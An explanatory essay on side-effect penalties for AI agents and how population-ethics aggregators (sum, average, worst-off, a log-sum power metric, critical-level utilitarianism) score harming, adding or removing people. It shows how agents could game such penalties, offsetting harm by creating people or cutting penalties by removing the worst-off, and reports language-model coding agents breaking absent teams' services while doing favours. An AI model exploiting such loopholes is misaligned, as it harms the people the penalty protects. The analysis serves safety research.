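# Critical-Level and Other Variable-Population Welfare Functions as Side-Effect Penalties for AI

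## Side-effect penalties and the problem of a changing population

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent harms other people or its surroundings during a task. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues listed unwanted side effects among the open problems in AI safety. Variable-population welfare functions come from social choice theory, an older field that studies how to combine many people's interests into a single ranking of outcomes. Most of that field assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, but variable-population functions rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Critical-level functions do this by setting a level of welfare that a new life must exceed to make an outcome better.

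Side-effect penalties must deal with a changing population when an agent's actions affect who exists, as many familiar policies and events do. *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) lists child allowances, the education of young women, environmental degradation and war among the things that change how many people will live and who they will be. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) adds climate change, which may reduce the number of people the planet can support. An AI system that allocates housing, medical care or flood defences can also affect how many people live and who they are. A penalty for harming people needs an aggregator, a formula that combines the welfare of many people into one number or ranking. An aggregator built for a fixed list of people can give badly wrong results when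 the list changes.

### One robot, one task

Suppose a robot has a single task, to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Its designers reward it for speed and never thought to mention vases, so the robot walks straight through the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use cases like this one to set out the usual form of a penalty. A few terms come from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. A state is a complete description of the robot's surroundings at one moment. A value function gives, for each state, the total reward that someone can expect to collect from there onward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. A baseline is the state with which the designers compare the actual one. At each step the robot receives

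r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, d(s′; b) measures how far the resulting state s′ departs from the baseline b, and β is the penalty weight. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds the shortcut saves. A robot told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large, whereas a flat ban on irreversible change would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

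Much of the difficulty lies in the baseline. The starting state fails as a baseline as soon as anything else in the environment is changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline, the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, removes this incentive to interfere but creates another. In a second toy world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline.

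A stepwise version compares each state with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, which removes the motive to undo the rescue. But it misses some delayed harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the store. Wind will then knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it again, so it has no reason to close it. Their remedy was to go back to comparing with inaction from the start of the task.

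The choice of baseline also determines which births and deaths an agent is held responsible for. A penalty measured against the starting state attributes every death from old age during the task to the agent, whereas one measured against inaction counts only the deaths the agent causes.

Krakovna and colleagues write the better versions of the measure d in one general form. They take several sources of value, compute how each one's value now differs from its value at the baseline, apply a function f to each difference, and add up the weighted results. If f keeps only decreases, improvements do not affect the penalty. If f takes the absolute difference, the agent is penalized for improvements as well. In their own measure, relative reachability, the sources of value are states that the agent could still reach, so the penalty protects the agent's range of options.

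### Putting other people into the formula

People care about more than a robot's options. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that takes puddles at full speed, which is optimal for travel time and drenches the pedestrians. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore replaced the agent's own value functions with those of others. Their agent works alone until it finishes, other agents then use the same surroundings, and at its last step the first agent receives

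α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where r₁ is its own task reward and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much its own reward and the effect on others count. F depends on a set of value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The set can stand for several people, for several guesses about one person, or for a mixture. The main choices of F are:

- expected value: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)
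- worst-off: F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among all V with positive probability
- losses only: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

When each V belongs to a different person, the worst-off form depends only on whoever fares worst. The 2021 paper also has a version for an agent that is unsure what each person values. It averages over the guesses about each person, multiplies the average by a weight for that person, and takes the lowest result. However, if values are positive, a larger weight raises a person's score and makes that person less likely to set the minimum, so more "caring" means less protection. The problem doesn't show up in the paper's grid worlds, where every step subtracts a point and the values are negative.

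Without discounting, rewarding the agent with min(V(s′), V(s₀)) amounts to penalizing it for any drop in V below V(s₀). The reward equals V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0), and the agent can change only the second term because V(s₀) is fixed.

In an experiment in the conference version, *Be Considerate* (2022), the choice of F changes where an agent leaves a shared doll. Six agents, each with its own entrance, take turns playing with the doll, and the first decides where to leave it for the rest. With the expected-value form, the first agent leaves the doll close to the majority. With the worst-off form, it minimises the doll's distance to the agent furthest away. With the losses-only form, it returns the doll to its original position, because any move would make things worse for agent 6.

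The best-known test uses Craft-World, a small grid modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to build a box in a factory that opens with a single key. When the first agent gives the second no weight, it leaves with the key and the second can build nothing. When it gives the second more than a negligible weight, it returns the key before leaving. In a variant where both work at once, returning the key lowers the first agent's return from −24 to −25 and raises the second's from −123 to −33, so the switch comes at a weight of one ninetieth. All these returns are negative, which becomes a problem once someone has to decide where zero lies. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and the two merely swap returns. In the version where they take turns, still larger weights led the first agent to haul extra materials for the second, which lowered their average return.

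This demonstration took place in a toy world where the agent knew the other agent's value function exactly and could not create or remove agents.

### Penalties for language-model agents

By 2026 the agents being tested were language models working on shared software. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two such agents separate coding tasks in one repository. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned, and the rules required such requests to go through a reviewer who had stopped responding. The owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. Every task in the penalty experiment was designed so that the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team, while a more careful change would have satisfied the other agent and broken nothing.

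In a further condition, the scoring instructions included an explicit side-effect penalty. Agents earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed and lost 10 for each of an absent team's tests that failed. The share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, or from 68 favours to 34 across the 200 tasks in each condition. The agents also did favours on fewer tasks, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and their colleagues' success rate dropped by the same seven points.

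This result is weaker evidence for penalties than it looks, because agents in the penalty condition received information as well as a deduction: they saw a running record of how many of the absent teams' tests had failed. In two further conditions, agents lost no points and only received automated reports on what they had broken. Harm among favours fell to 25.5% with a plain report and 20.7% with a report that traced each failure to the edit that caused it, while favours became more frequent. All of these results come from one model, which was told about the penalty in its instructions but not trained on it.

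Other recent work studies what agents do for others when no penalty applies. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models gave up their places in a computing queue to other models, to the detriment of their own jobs, and both Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family. Models that favor their own family in this way aggregate welfare with unequal weights that nobody chose.

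### Net and loss-only penalties

When an agent affects several people, its designers have to decide whether a gain to one can make up for a loss to another. A net penalty lets gains to some offset losses to others, because it applies to the drop in aggregate welfare from the baseline. If W is the aggregator, the penalty is β × [W(baseline) − W(outcome)], and designers may set it to zero when the difference is negative so that the agent gets no reward for an overall improvement. A loss-only penalty ignores gains and adds up each person's loss from the baseline. It is β times the sum, over all people, of max(welfare at baseline − welfare in outcome, 0).

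*Be Considerate* can produce either. If each V belongs to one person, the losses-only form is a loss-only penalty in this sense. But the paper also allows a single V to combine the values of several people. The minimum then applies to the group's total, so one member's gain can offset another's loss. The paper notes that the agent's best plan might still be to do harm and then "just enough good to counterbalance" it.

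Loss-only penalties have problems even when the population is fixed. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) calls the sum of individual harms the most straightforward measure of harm to a society, but notes that under any such sum, enough moderate headaches outweigh a premature death. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead sets a minimum level for each person's welfare and gives people more influence over the model's behavior if the model would push them below that level.

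A net penalty has a further weakness when the agent can change who exists. Suppose a building scheme lowers one resident's welfare by 4 units, and the penalty is based on the drop in the town's total welfare. If the scheme also brings into existence two people with welfare 2 each, the total does not drop and the penalty is zero, though the resident has still lost 4 units. If the penalty is based on the drop in average welfare instead, the agent can restore the average by getting rid of people who are below it.

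A loss-only penalty blocks the first of these moves because newcomers' gains don't count. It still needs a list of people whose losses count and a welfare value for anyone who exists in only one of the two states. The coding experiment has the same gap. Its penalty counted failed tests, so if an agent had been able to remove a team and its tests from the project, the score would have shown no loss.

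### Comparing populations of different sizes

Social choice theorists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to compare such outcomes, and their terms recur throughout the subject.

Variable-population welfare functions measure welfare over a whole life, on a scale with a fixed zero. By convention, zero is the welfare of a neutral life, which is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences. Someone whose good and bad hours cancel out lives a neutral life. A life with positive welfare is worth living, and one with negative welfare is bad for the person living it. These definitions don't determine whether adding a person improves the world.

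A critical level is the welfare at which adding one person, with everyone else unaffected, makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If the critical level is 4, adding a person at 5 is an improvement, adding one at 4 changes nothing, and adding one at 3 makes things worse even though that person's life is worth living. The critical level can also be zero, the same as the welfare of a neutral life. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that this is the case in ordinary total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare.

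Setting the critical level at zero leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion in 1984: for any population of very happy people, some far larger population with lives barely worth living is better. A thousand people at welfare 100 have a total of 100,000, so 100,001 people at welfare 1 count as better. Avoiding this is one of the main reasons for raising the level above zero, but a positive level leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with lives worth living. With a critical level of 4, adding one person at −1 lowers the value of the population by 5, while adding six people at 3 lowers it by 6, so adding the one person with a bad life counts as better.

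The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* lists critical-level theories as one of five main families, along with the total view, the average view, theories that behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, and "person-affecting" views. Any ranking from these families that can compare populations of different sizes is a variable-population ordering, and could in principle serve as the aggregator inside a penalty.

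Nobody seems to have published a side-effect penalty that uses a critical level. The nearest thing is in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, who design an objective, not a penalty, and measure power instead of welfare. A person's power, I, grows with the number of goals that the person could attain, and the aggregate over all humans is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

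where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. One of their axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. Every real person has finite power and adds a positive term to the sum, so every real person who joins lowers P. Read as a population ordering, the formula has its critical level at infinity. Heitzig and Potham do not draw that consequence. They say in their conclusion that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large contexts, as they do in welfare theory, and leave the matter there.

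The literature on side effects and the literature on population ethics barely overlap. The effect of a critical level in a side-effect penalty has to be derived from both, and no experiment has yet tested the result.

### Three people and three plans

In a small example for checking the derivations, three people have welfare 10, 6 and 2 at the baseline. An agent can complete its task by any of three plans that earn the same task reward, so its choice among them depends only on the penalty.

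| | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10, 6, 2 |
| Plan 1 | 6, 6, 2 |
| Plan 2 | 6, 6, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Plan 3 | 6, 6 |

Plan 1 lowers the first person's welfare from 10 to 6. Plan 2 does the same and adds four people at 3, whose lives are worth living but not especially good. Plan 3 also lowers the first person to 6 and removes the person at 2. The table does not specify whether "removes" means that this person dies early or never lives at all, and only some aggregators treat the two cases differently.

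The first person loses 4 under every plan. People disagree in good faith about whether the four newcomers make Plan 2 better than Plan 1. It is much harder to accept that their arrival should cancel the penalty for harming somebody else. It is harder still to accept that an agent should receive a smaller penalty for Plan 3 than for Plan 1 because one of the people it might have been penalized for harming is gone.

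## What existing penalty formulas imply about adding and removing people

To compare the three plans, an aggregator must score populations of three, seven and two people. Any aggregator that can do this implies a critical level, whether or not its designers thought about newcomers. One can find a formula's critical level by adding one person at an unknown welfare and solving for the value that leaves the score unchanged.

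A population usually has only one critical level. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) note in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* that there is at most one if strong Pareto holds, meaning that an outcome is better whenever somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. If 3 and 5 were both critical levels, adding a person at 3 and adding the same person at 5 would be equally good, but strong Pareto implies that adding them at 5 is better.

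They also show that the critical levels, together with the rankings of equal-sized populations, settle every other comparison. For example, suppose Plan 1 leaves three people and Plan 2 leaves seven. Adding four imaginary people to Plan 1, each at the critical level, by definition leaves it equally good, and both plans then have seven people. If the critical level is zero, Plan 1 becomes 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, and Plan 2 is clearly better. If the critical level is Plan 1's average, the four enter at about 4.67 each, and Plan 1 is better.

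### Sum or average

The formulas in *Be Considerate* can be either sums or averages. In the expected-value form, the weights are probabilities, which add up to one. If six people have one V each and equal weights, the result is their average, and when a seventh arrives each weight has to fall from 1/6 to 1/7. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version with numbered individuals, which adds up each person's expected value times that person's caring coefficient, so a seventh person adds a seventh term. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) repeats both versions as a proposal for AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. As long as the same people exist in every outcome and count equally, the sum is a multiple of the average, so the choice between them hardly matters.

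If the score is a sum of welfare, adding a person at welfare w changes it by w, so the critical level is zero and newcomers can offset a harm, as in the building scheme. Even newcomers with welfare barely above zero can do this, since 4,000 people at 0.001 cancel a harm of 4. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at 10 with 101 people at 1, and the larger group has the higher total, 101 to 100. An agent that lowered ten people's welfare from 10 to 1 and brought 91 others into existence at 1 would therefore receive no penalty, which is a small-scale case of the repugnant conclusion.

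Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, discuss a family case that Derek Parfit devised. A disabled child will have a neutral life, at welfare 0, unless the family spends extra resources on the child. If it does, the child has welfare 5 and the parent has 6. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The sum ranks the second outcome higher, at 12 against 11, which conflicts with many people's moral intuition. Suppose an agent allocates the family's support and the first outcome is its baseline. If the agent brings about the second outcome instead, the existing child has welfare 0 rather than 5, and the net penalty is zero.

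Blackorby and his co-authors hold that nobody gains by coming into existence, because people who do not exist have no interests. On that view, the second child's 6 units don't compensate anyone. A defender of the sum can accept this and answer that one outcome may be better than another without being better for any particular person. That is a reasonable position about which outcomes are good, but a much weaker reason to waive a penalty for harm, because the penalty is meant to protect the child who already exists.

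The second problem with the sum is that its critical level is zero on whatever scale the value functions use. In Craft-World, all returns are negative, so every newcomer lowers the sum. When the two agents share the key, their returns add up to −58 if both count equally. If the first agent could keep the second from ever existing, the total would be −24. The game has no such move, so the problem never came up. Designers can add any constant to every value function without affecting comparisons between outcomes with the same people, but the constant can change comparisons when the number of people varies, because it counts once per person. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and they suggest adjusting the caring coefficients to correct for this. However, a coefficient only stretches a scale and cannot move its zero to the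 welfare of a neutral life.

If the score is average welfare, adding a person with welfare w to n people with mean m changes it by (w − m)/(n + 1), so the critical level is the current mean, m. The same holds when people have unequal weights and m is the weighted mean. If the newcomer has weight p and everyone else's weight is multiplied by 1 − p, the new score is (1 − p) × m + p × w, which equals m only if w = m.

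An agent with this aggregator receives a penalty for adding anyone below the mean, however good that person's life is. If it can only remove people from the baseline of 10, 6 and 2, it scores highest by leaving only the person at 10. Whether killing someone counts as a removal depends on whether the list covers everyone alive now or everyone who ever lives. In a very large population, one agent can hardly change the mean, so the critical level is practically fixed.

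If the mean is negative, so is the critical level. Blackorby and his co-authors give the example of two people at 6 and −14, whose mean is −4. Adding a third person at −2, whose life is bad for them, raises the mean and so counts as an improvement. Sakamoto's example starts with ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the mean to 1.82, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. The net penalties are 8.18 and 1, so an agent that had to choose between these additions would create the person with the bad life.

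### The worst-off person

Under the worst-off form, adding a person at or above the current minimum leaves the score unchanged, and adding one below it lowers the score. Every level from the minimum upward is therefore a critical level. There can be several critical levels because this aggregator violates strong Pareto. For example, if the first person in Plan 1 went back up from 6 to 10, the score would still be 2.

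Removals are the more serious problem. Designers choose the worst-off form to protect whoever fares worst. But if one person is worse off than everyone else, an agent that can change who is counted can raise the score to the next-lowest welfare by removing that person. Removing anyone else leaves the score unchanged.

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest a generalized Gini function, a softer version that gives larger weights to people with lower expected returns. Its critical level depends on whether the weights are rescaled to add up to one, a choice that doesn't affect rankings when the population is fixed. Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, from the worst-off person upward. The baseline then scores 2 + 6/2 + 10/4 = 7.5. A newcomer moves everyone who is better off to a smaller weight, and the newcomer's own weighted return has to make up for that loss. Without rescaling, the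 critical level is 5.5, because 2 + 5.5/2 + 6/4 + 10/8 is also 7.5. With rescaling, it is about 7.14. Both versions rank Plan 3 above the baseline.

### A formula in which every newcomer is a loss

Heitzig and Potham derived the aggregator in their objective from explicit axioms, one of which determines how newcomers count.

The formula starts from a single person's power. A goal is a set of states in which the person might want the world to be. For each possible goal g, the person has a capability C(g), which is 1 if the goal is already attained and otherwise the chance of attaining it later, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

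I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the person's possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can pick any one of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits of power, so two options give 1 bit and eight give 3. The exponent ζ favors reliability. With ζ = 2, the value they lean towards, a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits, whereas a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit.

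In the aggregate P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I), a person with k certain options adds 1/k to the sum when ξ = 1. Someone with eight options adds 1/8, and someone with 1,024 adds 1/1,024. P falls as the sum grows.

Nine axioms lead to this formula. The early ones require P to depend only on people's individual power, to treat everyone alike and to rise continuously whenever anyone's power rises. An independence axiom requires that if someone has the same power in two states, the level of that power doesn't affect which state ranks higher. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, P must then be an increasing function F of a sum of terms f(I), one for each person. These axioms still allow F and f to differ for every population size, so they don't determine how adding a person changes P.

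The next axiom, "disempowerment focus", links populations of different sizes by requiring that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. F and f must then be the same for every number of people, and f must approach zero as power grows without limit. Since f always rises with power, it must approach zero from below, so it is negative for every finite level of power. The critical level is therefore already infinite at this point, before the other axioms have fixed the shape of f.

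The axioms require that multiplying everyone's capabilities by the same discount not change the ranking, which leaves three possible shapes for f. Heitzig and Potham then require either that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise P, or that one person can suffer a loss too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Either requirement leaves only −2^(−ξ · I), up to a constant factor. The outer logarithm comes from an axiom that the power of a person facing two unrelated situations should be the sum of their power in each.

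The main reason for assuming disempowerment focus was a worry that people would lose power, not anything to do with births. The assumption was also meant to give the most powerful people no weight in the limit. A weaker assumption would have achieved both aims. Suppose each person's term were b − 2^(−ξ · I) for some positive constant b, where disempowerment focus sets b to zero. Extra power for somebody already very powerful would still count for almost nothing, and any two outcomes with the same people would rank as before. But adding a person would be neutral when their I = −log₂(b)/ξ. With ξ = 1 and b = 1/8, this critical level is 3 bits. The change would require dropping the outer logarithm and the axiom behind it, because the quantity inside the logarithm could fall to zero or below.

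Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already reached the same ranking more directly. They picked −2^(−ξ · I) as a natural choice among standard inequality-averse functions, and it happens to have no constant term. They set ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. Taking one person from 1 bit to 0 raises the sum of 2^(−I) by 1/2, and no gain to another person who has at least 1 bit can lower it by that much. In the 2026 version, ξ is adjustable, and a last choice outweighs any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each.

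With ξ = 1, adding a person who has one binary choice increases the sum by 1/2, as does taking away an existing person's last binary choice, so the formula treats the two as equally bad. If N people all have the same power I, then P = ξ · I − log₂ N, so each doubling of the population lowers P by one bit. With ξ = 1, everyone would need twice as many options to offset this. If half the population vanished and the survivors' power stayed the same, P would rise by one bit.

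In Heitzig and Potham's model this can't happen, because the set of humans is fixed. Someone who dies stays on the list, and if that person's power falls to 0 bits, their term in the sum rises to 1, its maximum, so killing is heavily penalized. Births are harder to fit in. A future person could be on the list from the start, with 0 bits until birth, but then being born with 3 bits cuts their term from 1 to 1/8 and raises P. The formula's critical level is therefore infinite if the list grows with each birth, and 0 bits if possible people are on it in advance.

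Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large contexts, but a single birth is enough to raise them. They also suggest using their metric as a limit on an agent pursuing another goal. An action would be permissible only if long-term power were expected to be at least what it would be if today's aggregate lasted forever. This is close to a net penalty with unlimited weight. If the list of people could grow, an ordinary birth would breach the limit unless other people gained enough power to make up for it.

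Their experiment could not have shown any of this. It had one robot and one human, whose path to a goal was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without being told what the human wanted. That is good evidence for the measure of individual power. But with one human, P is just ξ times I, so the experiment did not test how the formula aggregates across people.

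### The three plans scored

The net penalties below use β = 1 and are zero when the score improves on the baseline. The log-sum rows use welfare in place of bits of power and set ξ = 1.

| Aggregator | Implied critical level | Plan 1: harm one | Plan 2: harm one, add four | Plan 3: harm one, remove one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | current mean | 1.33 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Worst-off | any level from the minimum up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
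| Log-sum | infinite | 0.08 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Log-sum, removed person stays on the list at 0 | infinite for newcomers | 0.08 | 1.55 | 1.95 |

Under the sum, Plan 3 has the largest penalty, 4 for the harm and 2 for the missing person, as most people would expect. But Plan 2 has no penalty. Its total is 26 against a baseline of 18, so the agent could do another 8 units of harm without a penalty. For example, it could lower the first person's welfare from 6 to −2, which would make that person's life bad for them.

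Under the average, the first person's loss lowers the mean by 1.33 and removing the person at 2 raises it by the same amount, so the penalty for Plan 3 is zero. The log-sum penalty for Plan 1 is tiny because someone who falls from 10 bits to 6 still has 64 options. Adding the four newcomers, who have eight options each, makes the penalty twenty times as large. Welfare isn't measured in bits, and the size of these numbers changes with the unit, but in the first log-sum row Plan 3 has no penalty and Plan 2 has a larger penalty than Plan 1 whatever the unit.

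These scores are also based on the assumption that an improvement adds nothing to the agent's reward. The expected-value and worst-off forms in *Be Considerate* do reward improvements, because the agent receives the whole score as part of its reward. With a caring coefficient of 1 and no discounting, Plan 2 would give the agent 8 more than the baseline under the sum, and Plan 3 would give it 4 more under the worst-off form. If the agent maximized the log-sum, Plan 3 would give it 3.09 more. An agent would then have a reason to add or remove people even if its task did not call for it.

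Plan 1 causes the harm that all three plans share and changes nothing else. It has the strictly lowest penalty only in the last row, where the dead stay on the list. A larger β doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for Plan 1 and leaves the zero penalties at zero. Under the sum, an agent will choose Plan 2 over Plan 1 whenever bringing the four people into existence reduces its task reward by less than 4β, so a larger β makes the agent willing to give up more reward to add them.

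## A single critical level, at zero or above it

Each formula scored so far has a critical level that nobody chose directly. Critical-level utilitarianism sets this level explicitly and keeps it the same for every population. Derek Parfit proposed fixed levels in the 1970s and 1980s. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, derived a family of such rankings from axioms, and they later defended that family at length with Walter Bossert.

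### The formula

The simplest version ranks outcomes by

W = Σ (uᵢ − c)

where uᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare, c is the critical level, and the sum covers everyone in the population. With c = 3, the baseline of 10, 6 and 2 scores 7 + 3 − 1 = 9. The person at 2 lowers the score by 1, although that person's life is worth living.

For n people with mean welfare m, the sum equals n × (m − c). Adding people at the same mean makes the outcome better if m is above c and worse if m is below c. Any population with a mean above c ranks above any population with a mean below c, whatever their sizes. When c is zero, the formula is total utilitarianism.

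Subtracting 3 from everyone's welfare and then adding up gives the same ranking as setting the critical level c to 3, so the value of c has no meaning until the welfare of a neutral life is fixed. Spears and Budolfson (2021) note in *Repugnant conclusions* that the philosopher John Broome argues for a critical-level ranking but sets the zero of his welfare scale at the critical level, which may or may not be the welfare of a neutral life.

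The generalised version first passes each person's welfare through a function g:

W = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)]

Here g is continuous and increasing, with g(0) = 0. If g is also strictly concave, the same loss lowers the score more for someone who is worse off. For example, if g(u) = 1 − 2^(−u/4), a fall from 6 to 2 lowers the score by 0.35, exactly twice as much as a fall from 10 to 6. The critical level is still c, because g(u) exceeds g(c) only when u exceeds c, so a concave g can change the size of a penalty for adding someone but can't turn it into a credit.

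Heitzig and Potham's axioms set the constant b in their power formula to zero. If b were positive, the formula would belong to this generalised family, with power in place of welfare.

### Why the level has to be the same everywhere

Blackorby and colleagues show in their 2005 paper that the generalised formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms. In what follows, u, v and w are lists of welfare levels, (u, w) is the lists u and w joined together, u ≽ v means "u is at least as good as v", and u ~ v means "u and v are equally good".

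- Anonymity: if v is u in a different order, then u ~ v.
- Strong Pareto: among populations of the same size, raising somebody's welfare and lowering nobody's is an improvement.
- Continuity: among populations of the same size, tiny changes in welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.
- Weak existence of critical levels: for at least one population u, there is a level c with (u, c) ~ u.
- Existence independence: (u, w) ≽ (v, w) if and only if u ≽ v.

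The main axiom supporting critical-level utilitarianism is existence independence. If some people have the same welfare in both outcomes, the ranking must be the same as it would be if they had never existed. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with the family that must choose between helping a disabled child and having a second child. They add Euclid, who is long dead and unaffected by the choice. If his lifetime welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 when the family helps the first child and 4 when it has the second. If his welfare was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child ranks higher. An average utilitarian would therefore have to find out how Euclid's life went before advising the family. Under critical-level utilitarianism, Euclid adds the same amount to the value of both outcomes, so his welfare doesn't affect the ranking.

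Their other example is a group of colonists who leave Earth, settle on a planet of a distant star and lose contact for good. If existence independence holds, the colonists can make their decisions without knowing whether anyone on Earth is still alive.

The critical level c must be the same for every population. Suppose c is a critical level for one population u, so that (u, c) ~ u. By existence independence, adding any other population v to both sides gives (u, v, c) ~ (u, v). The same axiom lets us remove u from both sides, which leaves (v, c) ~ v. Hence c is also a critical level for v, and strong Pareto rules out a second one. Sakamoto also observes that if one population has a critical level, every population has that same level.

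For populations of a given size, independence means that trade-offs between some people can't depend on how others are doing. Debreu's theorem, which Heitzig and Potham used, then yields a sum of terms g(uᵢ), and existence independence makes g the same for every size. Adding imaginary people at c to the smaller of two groups, as with Plans 1 and 2, brings it up to the larger group's size m. Subtracting m × g(c) from both sums then gives the formula above. A further axiom, incremental equity, requires a given rise in welfare to count equally whoever receives it, which removes g from the formula.

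One reason to reject existence independence, which Blackorby and colleagues concede, is that the total number of people who ever live might matter in itself. The critical level could then change with population size. But the axiom has a large practical advantage for an AI agent, because an agent that manages one building can leave the rest of the world out of its sum. If it used average welfare instead, it would have to know how strangers are living to tell whether a nearby birth was an improvement.

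Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived the same family from a related axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead. Their framework also rules out social discounting, which gives people's welfare less weight because they live later. Side-effect penalties usually contain a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 per year, a loss of 4 to someone a century from now would add about 1.5 to the penalty, so an agent could shrink its penalty by postponing the harm. Designers who want the guarantees that follow from the critical-level axioms would have to leave lifetime welfare undiscounted, even if they discount the task reward.

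### The case for zero

Whether c should be zero or positive depends on whether we accept Pareto plus, the axiom that adding a person with positive welfare is always an improvement if nobody else is affected. Blackorby and colleagues prove that c must be zero if we add to the five axioms both Pareto plus and the requirement that adding a person with a bad life always makes things worse. If we instead require the ranking to avoid the repugnant conclusion, c must be positive.

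They reject Pareto plus because it seems to assume that people who never exist have an interest in existing. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues for the total view in a way that avoids this objection. He compares three worlds, with scores here in millions.

| World | Population | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 | 97 |
| A+ | the same million at 101, and 99 million at 1 | 200 | −100 |
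| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 | 0 |

A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has the same people, a higher total and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. The same argument with larger populations and lives closer to zero gives the full repugnant conclusion.

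Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because a world is better if everyone who would exist in either world would prefer it out of self-interest. Blackorby and his co-authors would not count the newcomers' preferences, but Huemer points out that this makes no difference here, since the original million are better off in A+ and the newcomers are glad to be alive. With c = 3, A+ is nonetheless the worst of the three worlds by a wide margin. I think this is the most uncomfortable result for a positive critical level, because A+ harms nobody.

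Huemer also suspects that we judge newcomers differently before and after they arrive. In his example, a friend advises Jon and Mary not to have a third child because it would make them slightly worse off, which sounds reasonable. They have the child anyway, and she has a good life. Twenty years later, at dinner with the whole family, the friend says it would have been better had she never been born. Most people would find this offensive, though it only repeats the earlier advice in the past tense. A positive critical level c implies that the remark is true of any child whose life is worth living but falls below c.

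The intuition that Z is worse than A counts against all this. Huemer gives four reasons to distrust it. We tend to ask which world we would rather live in, which leaves out the number of people. We can't picture large numbers, so a billion people feel much like a million. We underestimate how much small amounts can add up to. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. And we easily mistake a life that is slightly good for one that is slightly bad.

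These points have persuaded a good part of the field that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive objection. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 economists and philosophers agree that an approach can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, though for different reasons. Some accept the conclusion as true, while others doubt that "a life barely worth living" is a well-defined idea. In a forum discussion, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), one reader objected that the statement was "really just a statement of opinion". It does contain little new argument, and it explicitly stops short of endorsing total utilitarianism, but it is evidence that specialists who know the objection well don't treat it as fatal.

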